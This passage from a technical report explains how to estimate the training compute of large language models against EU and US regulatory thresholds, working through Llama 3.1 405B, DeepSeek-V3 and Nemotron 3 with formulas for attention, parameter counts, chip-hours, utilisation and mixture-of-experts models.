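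In each layer, the attention part has two weight tables of 16,384 × 16,384 and two of 16,384 × 1,024, or 0.57 billion weights. The feed-forward part has three tables of 16,384 × 53,248, or 2.62 billion weights. The 126 layers together have 401.6 billion. Two vocabulary tables, one to turn tokens into lists of numbers and one to turn the result into predictions, add 4.2 billion, for a total of 405.8 billion. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can generate text, itemises the same attention and feed-forward tables.

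The token count is less certain. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens with a context window (the amount of text the model processes at once) of 8,192 tokens, then lengthened the window to about 131,000 in a further stage of roughly 800 billion tokens. One passage of the paper places that stage after the 15.6 trillion tokens, but another places it among the final stages of pre-training, so the 15.6 trillion may include it. If the 800 billion tokens were additional, 6ND rises by 5%, to 3.99 × 10^25.

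### Attention and long contexts

The largest omission from 6ND is computation that doesn't involve weights. In every layer, the model compares each token with the tokens before it and blends in information from them in proportion to their relevance. These steps multiply intermediate results by one another, so the amount of computation depends on the length of the text and can't be inferred from the parameter count.

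Call the width d, the number of layers L and the context length T. Comparing one token with one earlier token takes d multiplications and d additions per layer, and blending in that token's information takes the same again, which makes 4d operations per pair. A token near the start of the text has few predecessors and one near the end has almost T, so the average is T/2. The forward pass therefore spends about

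4d × T/2 × L = 2LTd

operations per token on attention. Kaplan and colleagues list the same amount alongside the 2N for the weights. In their standard design a layer has 12d² weights, so N = 12Ld², and the ratio of the two terms is

2LTd ÷ (2 × 12Ld²) = T ÷ 12d

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps such a term and counts the whole backward pass as twice the compute of the forward pass. Under that assumption, the ratio also holds for training.

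Llama's layers have a different shape from Kaplan's but almost the same number of weights, so the ratio still applies. At 8,192 tokens, the ratio is 8,192 ÷ (12 × 16,384), or about 4%. At 131,072 tokens, it is about 67%. Training on a token therefore takes 60% more compute in the longest context than in the standard one.

Doubling the length of a text doubles both the number of tokens and the average number of tokens before each one, so the attention work quadruples. Meta gives this as its reason for leaving long texts until late in the run. If Meta had trained on 131,072-token sequences throughout, 15.6 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.95 × 10^25. It limited long sequences to about 5% of the tokens, but they could still account for nearly half of the attention work in the run.

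Some counts ignore causal masking, the rule that a token may draw only on earlier ones, and assume that every token attends to the full context. This doubles the attention term, making the ratio T ÷ 6d. *LIMINAL* uses the full length, which is right for its purpose because a newly generated token attends to the whole context before it. In training, the average token attends to only half the context. But simple software may calculate all the pairs of tokens and discard half the results, so the doubled figure can be closer to the computation the chips performed.

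For Llama 3.1 405B the choices give the following totals, in units of 10^25 operations and with all 800 billion long-context tokens taken at full length:

| Where the long-context tokens belong | 6ND only | With attention to earlier tokens | With attention to the full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the 15.6 trillion | 3.79 | 4.07 | 4.35 |
| On top of the 15.6 trillion | 3.99 | 4.27 | 4.56 |

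Erben and colleagues made a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, close to the 4.07 × 10^25 in the table, and concluded that plain 6ND is good enough in most cases. They would switch to a finer formula if developers began training mainly on sequences above 100,000 tokens. Both counts are probably a little high, because Meta reached the full context length in six steps. Meta also stopped the model from attending across unrelated documents packed into the same sequence, which further reduces the computation needed when documents are short.

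### The condition in the Commission's footnote

The European Commission offers the formula 6PD (its P is N here) only for "some dense large" language models. Footnote 13 of its guidelines defines a model as "large" if its parameter count is "significantly larger" than its context length in tokens divided by twelve. According to the footnote, this keeps the context-dependent computation negligible.

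The ratio derived above shows that the condition should refer to the model's width. Kaplan and colleagues do use width, and treat the attention term as relatively small when the width exceeds a twelfth of the context length. This is too loose, because at exactly a twelfth, attention takes as much compute as all the weights together. Their own models, with contexts of 1,024 tokens, were far from that limit. The Commission's "significantly larger" is therefore an improvement, but replacing width with the number of parameters makes the test too easy to be useful. For a context of a million tokens, it requires significantly more than 83,000 parameters, and even a model near the lower EU threshold has about a billion.

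This looks like a drafting error. The same footnote refers readers to a source in "footnote 16", but that text has no footnote 16, and the reference to Kaplan and colleagues is in footnote 14.

The difference can decide whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Suppose a developer trained a model of that shape on 15 trillion tokens, all in sequences of 131,072. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Attention adds another 1.23 times that amount, bringing the total to about 1.4 × 10^25. The model fails the width test because 8,192 is less than a twelfth of the sequence length (about 10,900), but it passes the footnote's test, which compares its 70 billion parameters with the same 10,900.

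The wording comes from the draft whose content the Commission approved in July 2025. If the adopted text keeps it, a developer could cite the footnote to defend the lower figure, but the defence would be weak. Relying on the footnote for this model would plainly defeat its stated purpose, and the Commission separately expects an estimate to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported number. Attention alone exceeds that margin once the typical context is longer than 3.6 times the width, or about 29,500 tokens for this model. Replacing "number of parameters" with "width" would remove the problem.

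### Which parameters to include

An exact count leaves out the input vocabulary table (the embedding) and includes the output table. To read a token in, the computer looks up one row of the input table, which takes almost no arithmetic. To predict the next token, it multiplies its final result by every row of the output table, at the usual two operations per weight. Some models use one table for both jobs, and that table counts once.

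Studies differ on whether to count the input and output tables in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left both tables out, while Chinchilla, a later and equally influential study of model size and data, included them, and that both studies then applied 6ND. The choice makes little difference for Llama 3.1 405B, where each table holds about 0.5% of the parameters, but a large one for small models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that ignoring the output table understated the operations by roughly 10% for the larger models it examined and 90% for the smallest.

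Models near the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP are small enough that counting the embedding table can put them over it. A model with 1 billion parameters, a width of 2,048 and a single shared embedding table for 128,000 tokens has 262 million of its parameters in that table. If it is trained on 17 trillion tokens, its estimated training compute is 1.02 × 10^23 FLOP with the table and 7.5 × 10^22 without it. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, which puts the model above the threshold, although the paper it cites would leave the table out.

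Published formulas can also use the same letter for different parameter counts. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses P for the count without the tables and N for the count with them, so its "6P" is a different formula from the "6P" in the Commission's guidelines. The choice of formula also affects research results. In the same paper, the fitted exponent for how fast a model's error falls with added compute ranged from 0.065 to 0.074, depending on whether the formula included the tables and attention.

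### Which tokens to include

D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset as D would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 164.

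A similar mistake in fine-tuning is to count only the tokens that are scored. Developers often train a model on example conversations but score only its final response. Meta did this with Llama, whose fine-tuning examples averaged 846 tokens, only 310 of them in the final response. The model still processes the other 536, and the error signal still passes back through them, so all 846 belong in D.

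Many models also take in images and sound as tokens. For images, the developer cuts each picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The compute a patch requires depends on which parts of the model process it. Suppose a developer trains on 2 billion images of 1,000 patches each, or 2 trillion image tokens. If these go through a 100-billion-parameter language model as words do, they take 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If they go only through a separate image model of 1 billion parameters, which passes its results to the language model through a few added layers, the image model takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations, and the added layers need a separate count.

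For a model with several components, the developer should multiply each component's parameters by the number of tokens that pass through it, and add the results. This still fails for designs that apply the same weights many times across one image, because the compute they need grows with the size of the image. The Commission avoided this problem in its own list of examples by estimating the image generator's compute from chip-hours.

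### Frozen layers

Developers sometimes train only part of a model and keep the rest fixed, or frozen. A frozen weight needs no calculation of how the error depends on it, so Erben and colleagues count four operations per token instead of six. Their formula is

C = (2 × trained parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D

Suppose a developer attaches 10 billion new parameters to a frozen language model with 100 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion tokens. The training compute is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Treating all the parameters as trained would give 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and counting only the new ones would give 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a seventh of the actual total.

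The figure of four applies when the error signal has to travel back through the frozen weights to reach the trained ones. This happened when Meta added image recognition to Llama, because it inserted new layers into a frozen language model. But if all the frozen layers come before the trained ones, as with a fixed image model that feeds a trainable language model, the backward pass can stop before it reaches the frozen layers. Their weights then need only the two operations of the forward pass.

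### Recomputed activations

To calculate how the error depends on w₁, the computer needs x₁, the input that the weight received in the forward pass. If the chips discarded activations like x₁ to save memory, they must first recalculate them.

If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, they perform another 2ND operations, for a total of 8ND. The count stays at 6ND because the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude recomputation. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the chips would perform 5.05 × 10^25 operations, of which 3.79 × 10^25 would count. A developer could therefore perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations and correctly report 9 × 10^24.

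An architecture-based estimate needs no adjustment for recomputed activations, because the formula never includes the repeated forward pass. However, a measurement of the operations the chips performed can be up to a third higher than the estimate for this reason alone. The gap is smaller if the developer recomputes only some of the activations. Meta trained on 8,192-token sequences without recomputing activations, so the estimate and the measurement should nearly agree for the main part of its run.

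### The records this method needs

The basic formula takes two numbers for each stage of training, but defending the result takes more. A developer should keep:

- the layers, width and parameter count of each component, with the vocabulary tables listed separately;
- which components it trained and which it froze in each stage;
- the tokens that each component processed, including repeats, prompts, images and sound;
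- the spread of sequence lengths, and whether the attention term covers earlier tokens or the full context.

Erben and colleagues add a diagram of how data moves through the stages, and a formula for each stage linked to its supporting documents. Software called FLOP profilers can do part of the work by listing the operations a model's architecture requires. Developers may regard these details, especially the architecture and the size of the dataset, as trade secrets, which would make them hard for a regulator to obtain.

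The token count should come from a log of the run, because the run may not have followed its plan. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a schedule of 1.2 million steps, with batches that grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens. The full schedule would cover between 16.3 and 17.3 trillion tokens, depending on how Meta rounded the batch sizes, but the published total is 15.6 trillion. Meta may have stopped early, or the published total may omit part of the run. A running token count saved with each checkpoint would show which explanation is correct.

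## Estimating from hardware records

A developer can also estimate training compute from the chips it used and how long they ran. The European Commission calls this the hardware-based approach and gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips (in the last section it was the number of parameters), L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the average utilisation. Company records often combine the first two inputs into chip-hours. One chip-hour is 3,600 chip-seconds.

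The formula assumes that the number of chips stays the same. If it changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. Suppose a developer trains on 4,000 H100 chips for 20 days at 42% utilisation, and then on 8,000 for 30 days at 40%. With the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the two periods come to

4,000 × 20 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.42 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24

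8,000 × 30 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 8.2 × 10^24

The total is 1.11 × 10^25, just above the EU's higher threshold.

For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission averages the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This is exact only if every type achieves the same utilisation. Suppose 6,000 H100s run at 40% utilisation alongside 6,000 older A100s, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, at 50%. Over 30 days they perform 8.6 × 10^24 operations. Using the average peak speed and an average utilisation of 45% gives 9.1 × 10^24, which is 6% too high. A developer can avoid this error, without extra data, by calculating each type separately.

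### Llama 3.1 405B from its chip-hours

The chip-hours for Llama are in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers all three sizes of the model despite its title. The largest size took 30.84 million H100-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a utilisation of 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of the run. At 40%, the estimate is

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 4.39 × 10^25

The inputs are consistent with one another. The model card gives a power rating of 700 watts per chip, which matches the faster of the two H100 versions in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), so 989 trillion operations per second is the right peak speed. Meta's paper reports that each chip achieved about 400 trillion operations per second in the main configuration, or 40% of that peak. On 16,384 chips, 30.84 million chip-hours take 78 days, which is plausible given that Meta describes one 54-day stretch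 of the run.

The result is 16% higher than the 3.79 × 10^25 from 6ND, and 8% higher than the 4.07 × 10^25 that includes attention to earlier tokens. Attention accounts for nearly half of the gap with 6ND, and idle time could account for the rest. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, but its utilisation figures appear to cover only the time when the chips were working. If the 30.84 million hours include all the idle time, the estimate should fall by up to 10%, to no less than 3.95 × 10^25. Idle time of about 7% would bring it down to 4.07 × 10^25. The card defines the hours only as the total "required for training", so they might also include some fine-tuning.

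Another possible cause is how Meta counted the operations behind its utilisation figures. NVIDIA, in its instructions for speed tests on the same model, counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 trillion per token. This is 9% more than six operations per parameter, and close to the count that assumes every token attends to the full context. If Meta used the same convention, its utilisation figures and the hardware-based estimate are both about 4% higher than they would be if tokens attended only to earlier ones. The uncertainty has no legal effect here, because all of these totals are well above 10^25 and well below 10^26.

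### Chip-hours

A published number of chips or chip-hours may cover more than the model in question. Meta's cluster had 24,000 H100s, but the company used at most about 16,000 of them to pre-train Llama, so an outsider who used the cluster's size as N would get a result 50% too high. Notebookcheck, a computer news site, reported that the 405B model took 39.3 million chip-hours, but that is Meta's total for all three model sizes. Using that figure raises the estimate to 5.6 × 10^25.

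Some developers publish only a combined total. *ALLaM* (2024), which describes a family of Arabic and English models, gives about 5 million A100-hours for the whole training period. Each chip achieved between 135 and 167 trillion operations per second, so training the family took between 2.4 and 3.0 × 10^24 operations. That total is an upper limit for each model, but an outsider can't divide it among the models without further data.

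Large runs also stop often. Meta counted 466 interruptions in its 54-day stretch, or about one every three hours, and only 47 of them were planned. After an interruption, the chips sit idle until the job restarts, then repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. The loss can be small if recovery is quick. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced Llama's utilisation by only 1%.

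Idle time does not distort the estimate as long as the hours and the utilisation cover the same period. Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 H100s for 30 days and uses them for training 90% of that time, at 40% utilisation. Average utilisation over the 30 days is 36%, and the total is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer instead multiplies all the reserved hours by 40%, it gets 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and appears to have crossed the EU threshold.

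Evaluations and other excluded work cause a similar problem when they run on the same cluster. The developer can subtract them only if it has logged chip-hours by job. But a regulator would probably not want the log of every chip. Erben and colleagues point out that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and suggest that developers submit the average number of chips taking part, their average utilisation and the total running time.

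### Peak speed

Chip makers often advertise a peak speed that ordinary training can't use. NVIDIA's 2024 H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit format common in training, but according to a footnote, this speed assumes sparsity and is half as high without it. Structured sparsity means that two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Most training runs use dense arithmetic, without this pattern, so the correct peak speed for them is 989 trillion.

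Using the sparse figure doubles the estimate for Llama to 8.8 × 10^25. If the estimator also assumes 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its examples, the estimate rises to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. The sparse figure, 1,979 trillion, is also the H100's dense peak speed in an 8-bit format, so a developer should record the format along with the speed.

The estimate also depends on the version of the chip. The slower H100, which plugs into a standard server slot, has a dense peak of about 756 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format. Using the faster version's 989 trillion instead makes the estimate 31% too high.

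Utilisation is a share of a particular peak speed, so the estimator has to use that same peak speed in the formula. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second runs at 40% of its dense peak or 20% of its sparse peak. Either percentage gives the right total when used with its own peak, but combining the 20% with the dense peak halves the total. If the developer knows the achieved speed, it can multiply that by the chip-seconds and leave out H and U.

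### The kinds of utilisation

The Commission describes U only as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most developers train on). Engineers use "utilisation" for at least three different measurements.

Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, counts only the operations that the model mathematically requires. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates MFU for Meta's first LLaMA model, also from 2023, which had 65 billion parameters and processed about 380 tokens per second on each A100. At six operations per parameter for each token, that is 148 trillion useful operations per second, or 47.5% of the chip's peak. The published result is 49.46%, which matches a count that also includes attention over the full context.

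Hardware FLOP utilisation, or HFU, counts every calculation the chips perform, including recomputed activations. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling AI hardware, cites the training run for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, which achieved 57.8% HFU but only 46.2% MFU on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. The Commission lets developers leave out recomputation, so the formula should use MFU. Using HFU would overstate that run's total by 25%.

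A published speed in operations per second may also include recomputation. The training-time formula that accompanies Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, uses eight operations per parameter per token instead of six because it counts one repeated forward pass. To exclude the recomputation, the developer has to multiply a speed measured this way by 6/8.

Monitoring tools measure utilisation differently. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines it as the percentage of time during which one or more kernels, the small programs that a chip executes, was running. A single kernel is enough for the chip to register as busy, even if most of its circuits are idle or the kernel is exchanging data with other chips and doing hardly any arithmetic. PyTorch, the most common software for building models, returns the same percentage through its function *torch.cuda.utilization*.

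Suppose a developer uses 6.5 million H100-hours at an MFU of 38% and recomputes every forward pass. Its monitoring tool shows the chips busy 95% of the time.

| Measurement used for U | Value | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Model FLOP utilisation | 38% | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Hardware FLOP utilisation | 51% | 1.17 × 10^25 |
| Busy time from a monitoring tool | 95% | 2.2 × 10^25 |

The first total is correct, and it is the only one below the EU threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, a busy time of 95% would give 1.04 × 10^26 operations, more than twice the estimate at 40%. Using busy time this way nearly always makes the total too high, because chips perform no training operations while they are idle. Busy time is still useful for finding idle periods in the records.

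MFU also limits how independent the hardware-based estimate can be. Developers normally calculate it from the model's architecture and the speed of training:

U = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (N × H)

If a developer puts this utilisation figure into C = N × L × H × U, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving operations per token multiplied by the number of tokens, which is the architecture-based estimate. Llama's two totals still differ, partly because 6ND leaves out attention and perhaps also because Meta's chip-hours include idle time that its utilisation figures do not cover. The hardware estimate is an independent check only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as the chips' own operation counters (after subtracting recomputation) or similar training runs.

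### Published values and defaults

These are some published values for large language models:

| Model | Chips | Share of dense peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46.2% |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2,048 A100 | 49.5% |
| ALLaM (2024) | 128 to 1,024 A100 | 43 to 54%, possibly with recomputation |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024), on fewer chips | 8,192 H100 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, on more chips | 16,384 H100 | 41% |
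| Llama 3.1 405B, long contexts | 16,384 H100 | 38% |

Utilisation depends on how the run is arranged as well as on the chip. When Meta doubled the number of chips without changing the batch size, each group of chips had less work per step, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. Midday heat had a smaller effect, slowing the chips enough to vary Llama's training speed by 1 to 2% over the day. A measurement from one good hour is therefore less reliable than an average over the run.

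Recent estimates for models without published records rely on assumed utilisation. In 2025, Erben and colleagues gave 20 to 60% as the typical range for language models. The 50% that the Commission assumes is higher than all of Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 and well above the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu used for most pre-training runs. There is also little evidence of a trend in utilisation. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models in its study of what drives the growth in training compute. Utilisation rose by about 10% a year, but the uncertainty range ran from no growth to 20%.

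The estimate is proportional to utilisation, so the choice of default matters a good deal:

| Assumed utilisation | Llama 3.1 405B | A run of 6.5 million H100-hours | H100-hours needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 9.4 million |
| 40% | 4.4 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 1.16 × 10^25 | 5.6 million |

The default utilisation doesn't change Llama's legal position, but it determines whether the smaller run exceeds the EU's higher threshold. It also matters for an image generator, one of the models that the Commission used to justify the lower threshold. That model took 200,000 A100-hours, which comes to just above 10^23 at 50% utilisation. At 40% the total is 8.6 × 10^22, below the threshold.

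The 40% default fits the published values best of the three. If the other inputs are exact, it keeps the estimate within the Commission's 30% error margin whenever the true utilisation is between 28 and 52%, which covers nearly every value in the first table. A 50% default misses the margin if the true value is below 35%, and a 30% default misses it if the true value is above 39%. But a developer has little reason to use a default for its own run, since it can measure training speed directly.

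### When to use the hardware-based method

The hardware-based method works best when the operations are hard to derive from the model's design, as with AlphaGo Zero and some image models. Chip-hours include all of the work without a separate formula for each step. The method also helps when a developer has lost part of its token log, or never kept one for an early stage, but still has the chips' billing or scheduling records. But it needs a credible utilisation figure, and an unusual design may run much less efficiently than the language models in the table.

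Compute is harder to estimate on shared clusters. If two jobs run on the same chip, the usual monitoring tools can't measure each job's utilisation. The jobs may also use different number formats with different peak speeds. Erben and colleagues would apply the peak speed of the smallest format to the whole chip, which may overstate the total. Even when only one developer uses the cluster, chip-hours alone don't distinguish training from work that the Commission excludes. Running the excluded work on separate chips would make the records clearer but could slow communication between the jobs. If a developer generates synthetic data with another company's model over the internet, the developer's hardware records don't include those operations.

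The method is least reliable for reinforcement learning. Chips may sit idle while the longest answers finish or while outside software tests code, so a utilisation figure from pre-training is far too high for this stage. Denain and Wu have published two ranges for it, which together span 1 to 20%. For a stage of 1 million H100-hours, that gives between 3.6 × 10^22 and 7.1 × 10^23 operations, while a default utilisation of 40% would give 1.4 × 10^24. A developer that has logged the tokens the model generated and trained on can get a much narrower estimate from those counts and the model's architecture.

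## Mixture-of-experts models and low-precision arithmetic

The rule of six operations per parameter per token assumes that every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model does not use most of its parameters for any given token, so an estimate based on all of them can be too high by a factor of ten or more. Low-precision arithmetic causes a smaller error in hardware-based estimates. A chip has a different peak speed for each number format, and a developer that uses the speed for the wrong format can double its estimate.

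### How tokens reach the experts

In a dense transformer, each layer has one feed-forward part that every token goes through. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that part, in most of its layers, with many smaller ones called experts. Each of these layers also has a small table of weights called the router. The model multiplies a token's list of numbers by this table to get a score for each expert, sends the token through the few experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. The next token may go to different experts.

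An expert that a token skips has no effect on the prediction for that token, so the backward pass has nothing to calculate for it. Each weight that the token does use takes the normal six operations. Over a batch of millions of tokens almost every expert receives some, so training changes all the parameters even though each token uses only a fraction of them. The formula becomes

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × D

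DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a study of models built on this design, gives 37 billion active parameters per token, or about one eighteenth of the total. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The two possible counts are

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 (active parameters)

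6 × 6.71 × 10^11 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 (total parameters)

The first is a third of the EU's higher threshold and the second is six times that threshold.

The 37 billion figure follows from the model's dimensions. Of its 61 layers, 58 have experts, and each expert consists of three 7,168 × 2,048 tables, which together hold 44 million weights.

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Parameters (billions) | Used for each token (billions) |
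|---|---|---|
| Routed experts, 256 per layer, of which a token uses 8 | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared experts, one per layer | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Feed-forward parts of the three layers without experts | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routers and vocabulary tables | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 671 | 37.6 |

Each token uses only 3% of the routed experts but 5.6% of the parameters, because some parts of the model process every token. These include the shared experts, which developers add so that the routed experts don't each have to learn the same common patterns. Multiplying 671 billion parameters by 8/256 would give 21 billion, a little over half the number each token uses.

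### The Commission's wording

The European Commission describes the architecture-based method as a direct estimate of "the number of operations performed". The method's general rule multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in one combined forward and backward pass. Total parameters appear only in the shortcut for some dense models, 6 × P × D.

A developer that overlooked the word "dense" would estimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 6.0 × 10^25 operations and notify the Commission, although the model's actual pre-training compute is well below the threshold. Under the general rule, only active parameters count, because an idle expert performs no operations. None of the Commission's worked examples mentions experts, so it would be useful to add a sentence on them to the guidelines. The same reasoning applies to the American laws, which also set their thresholds in operations.

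The total parameter count can still matter in the EU. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the number of parameters among the criteria the Commission weighs when deciding whether to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk.

A reasonable objection to counting only active parameters is that it can understate how capable a mixture-of-experts model is. Such a model tends to be more capable than a dense model that takes the same number of operations per token, which is why developers use the design. DeepSeek reported better results for V3 than for other open models of the time, yet pre-training V3 took less than a tenth of the operations of Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a count that wrongly ranks V3 below Llama 3.1 405B is poorly suited to that purpose.

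Counting total parameters would correct the order in this case but create errors elsewhere. It would treat a model with 1,000 experts as ten times larger than one with 100, even if each token used the same number of weights and the extra experts improved the results only slightly. The laws also specify a count of operations, not parameters. If legislators think the mixture-of-experts design makes the threshold too lenient, they can lower it.

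### Small corrections to the active count

Developers don't all define active parameters in the same way, and even NVIDIA's reports on two of its open Nemotron models differ in which figure they give first. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives 3.2 billion active parameters, or 3.6 billion with embeddings. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) first gives 12.7 billion, which includes embeddings, then 12.1 billion without them. Including embeddings raises the compute estimate by 13% for Nano and 5% for Super. As with dense models, the figure without embeddings is closer to the computation performed.

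The published parameter count can also leave out some of the computation. DeepSeek-V3 and the two larger Nemotron 3 models learn to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one, and each additional prediction requires extra layers and another pass through the output vocabulary table. In Nemotron 3 Super, two prediction heads share one set of weights, so a parameter count includes those weights once even though every token goes through them twice. Based on the model's dimensions, the two heads add roughly 12% to the operations, and the 12.7 billion figure appears to omit them.

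For DeepSeek-V3, the extra prediction adds about 4% to the 6ND estimate. Attention to earlier tokens, which 6ND always omits, adds about 14% at the 4,096-token length used in pre-training. Including both raises the estimate to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 18% above 6ND. This doesn't change the model's legal position, but a developer just below a threshold would need to include both terms.

Uneven routing also makes the count less exact. Training software often gives each expert a fixed number of slots. Suppose each token in a group of 16,384 goes to 8 of 256 experts. Each expert receives 512 tokens on average, and the developer gives each one 640 slots to leave some room. If the router sends 700 tokens to one expert, the software drops 60 of them, and they continue to the next layer without that expert's output. If another expert receives only 400, the software fills the other 240 slots with zeros,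 called padding, which the chips multiply along with everything else.

Dropping tokens slightly reduces the true operation count. In a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, dropping 2% of the assignments would cut operations by about 1%, though DeepSeek dropped none. Padding has a larger effect: in the example, there are 25% more slots than assignments, and because routed experts account for a little over half of the model's operations, the chips would perform about 14% more operations than the formula gives.

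The Commission doesn't mention padding. The phrase "operations performed" suggests including it, but the Commission's general rule covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and multiplying zeros contributes nothing to them. The closest item on the Commission's list is recomputed activations, which a provider may leave out. Leaving out padding therefore seems defensible in the EU, although Casper and colleagues would count it. A developer should state whether its figure includes padding, because a hardware profiler will normally count it.

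### Experts that start from an earlier model

Training many experts from random values takes a lot of compute, so a developer sometimes starts from a dense model it has already trained, a method engineers call upcycling. The developer copies the feed-forward part of each layer several times to make the initial experts, adds a router and continues training. The copies soon diverge because they receive different tokens.

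Under the Commission's rule on reused weights, the training of the dense model belongs in the total. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then turns it into a mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters and trains that on another 25 trillion. The two stages take

6 × 3 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 2.7 × 10^24

6 × 5 × 10^10 × 2.5 × 10^13 = 7.5 × 10^24

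which together make 1.02 × 10^25. A developer that counted only the second stage would report a model three quarters of the way to the threshold that had in fact crossed it.

The first stage counts once, however many copies the developer makes, because the chips performed those operations only once. If the developer trains each copy separately before combining them, it has to add the operations used for that training. Eight copies trained with 5 × 10^23 operations each would add 4 × 10^24 operations to the total.

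A recent case may depend on the same rule. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models with about the same dimensions as Nemotron 3 Super and Nano. NVIDIA first adapted their prediction heads and then trained both models for 1 trillion tokens to match the outputs of larger Nemotron 3 models. This suggests that NVIDIA started from the earlier models' weights. For the new Super model, that stage took about 7.6 × 10^22 operations in the model's own passes, which is below even the EU's lower threshold. If the model started from Nemotron 3 Super's weights, its training compute also includes the earlier model's pre-training on 25 trillion tokens, and the total is about 2.0 × 10^24 operations.

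Averaging checkpoints from a single run adds nothing to the compute count. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model in the family, NVIDIA merged checkpoints saved over 500 billion tokens of training to obtain the weights for the next stage. All of those checkpoints came from training on the same 20 trillion tokens, which the developer has already counted.

### Open models of 2026

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the model has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. The table applies the simple formula to this model, smaller related models and DeepSeek-V3, using published active parameter counts that include embeddings.

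| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Operations by active count | Operations by total count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | 31.6 billion | 3.6 billion | 25 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 120.6 billion | 12.7 billion | 25 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
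| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^25 |

For three of the four models, the two counts fall on opposite sides of 10^25 operations, the threshold above which systemic risk is presumed. Nemotron 3 Ultra is the closest to the threshold on the correct count. Its pre-training falls 3.4 × 10^24 operations short, equal to about 10 trillion more training tokens. Context extension, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any private synthetic data also count toward the threshold.

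Other developers publish the size of a model without the number of tokens. In that case an outsider can calculate how many tokens it would take to reach the threshold. NVIDIA compares Ultra with three rivals and gives their sizes:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^25 by active count | Tokens needed by total count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
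| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Qwen-3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 98 trillion | 4.2 trillion |

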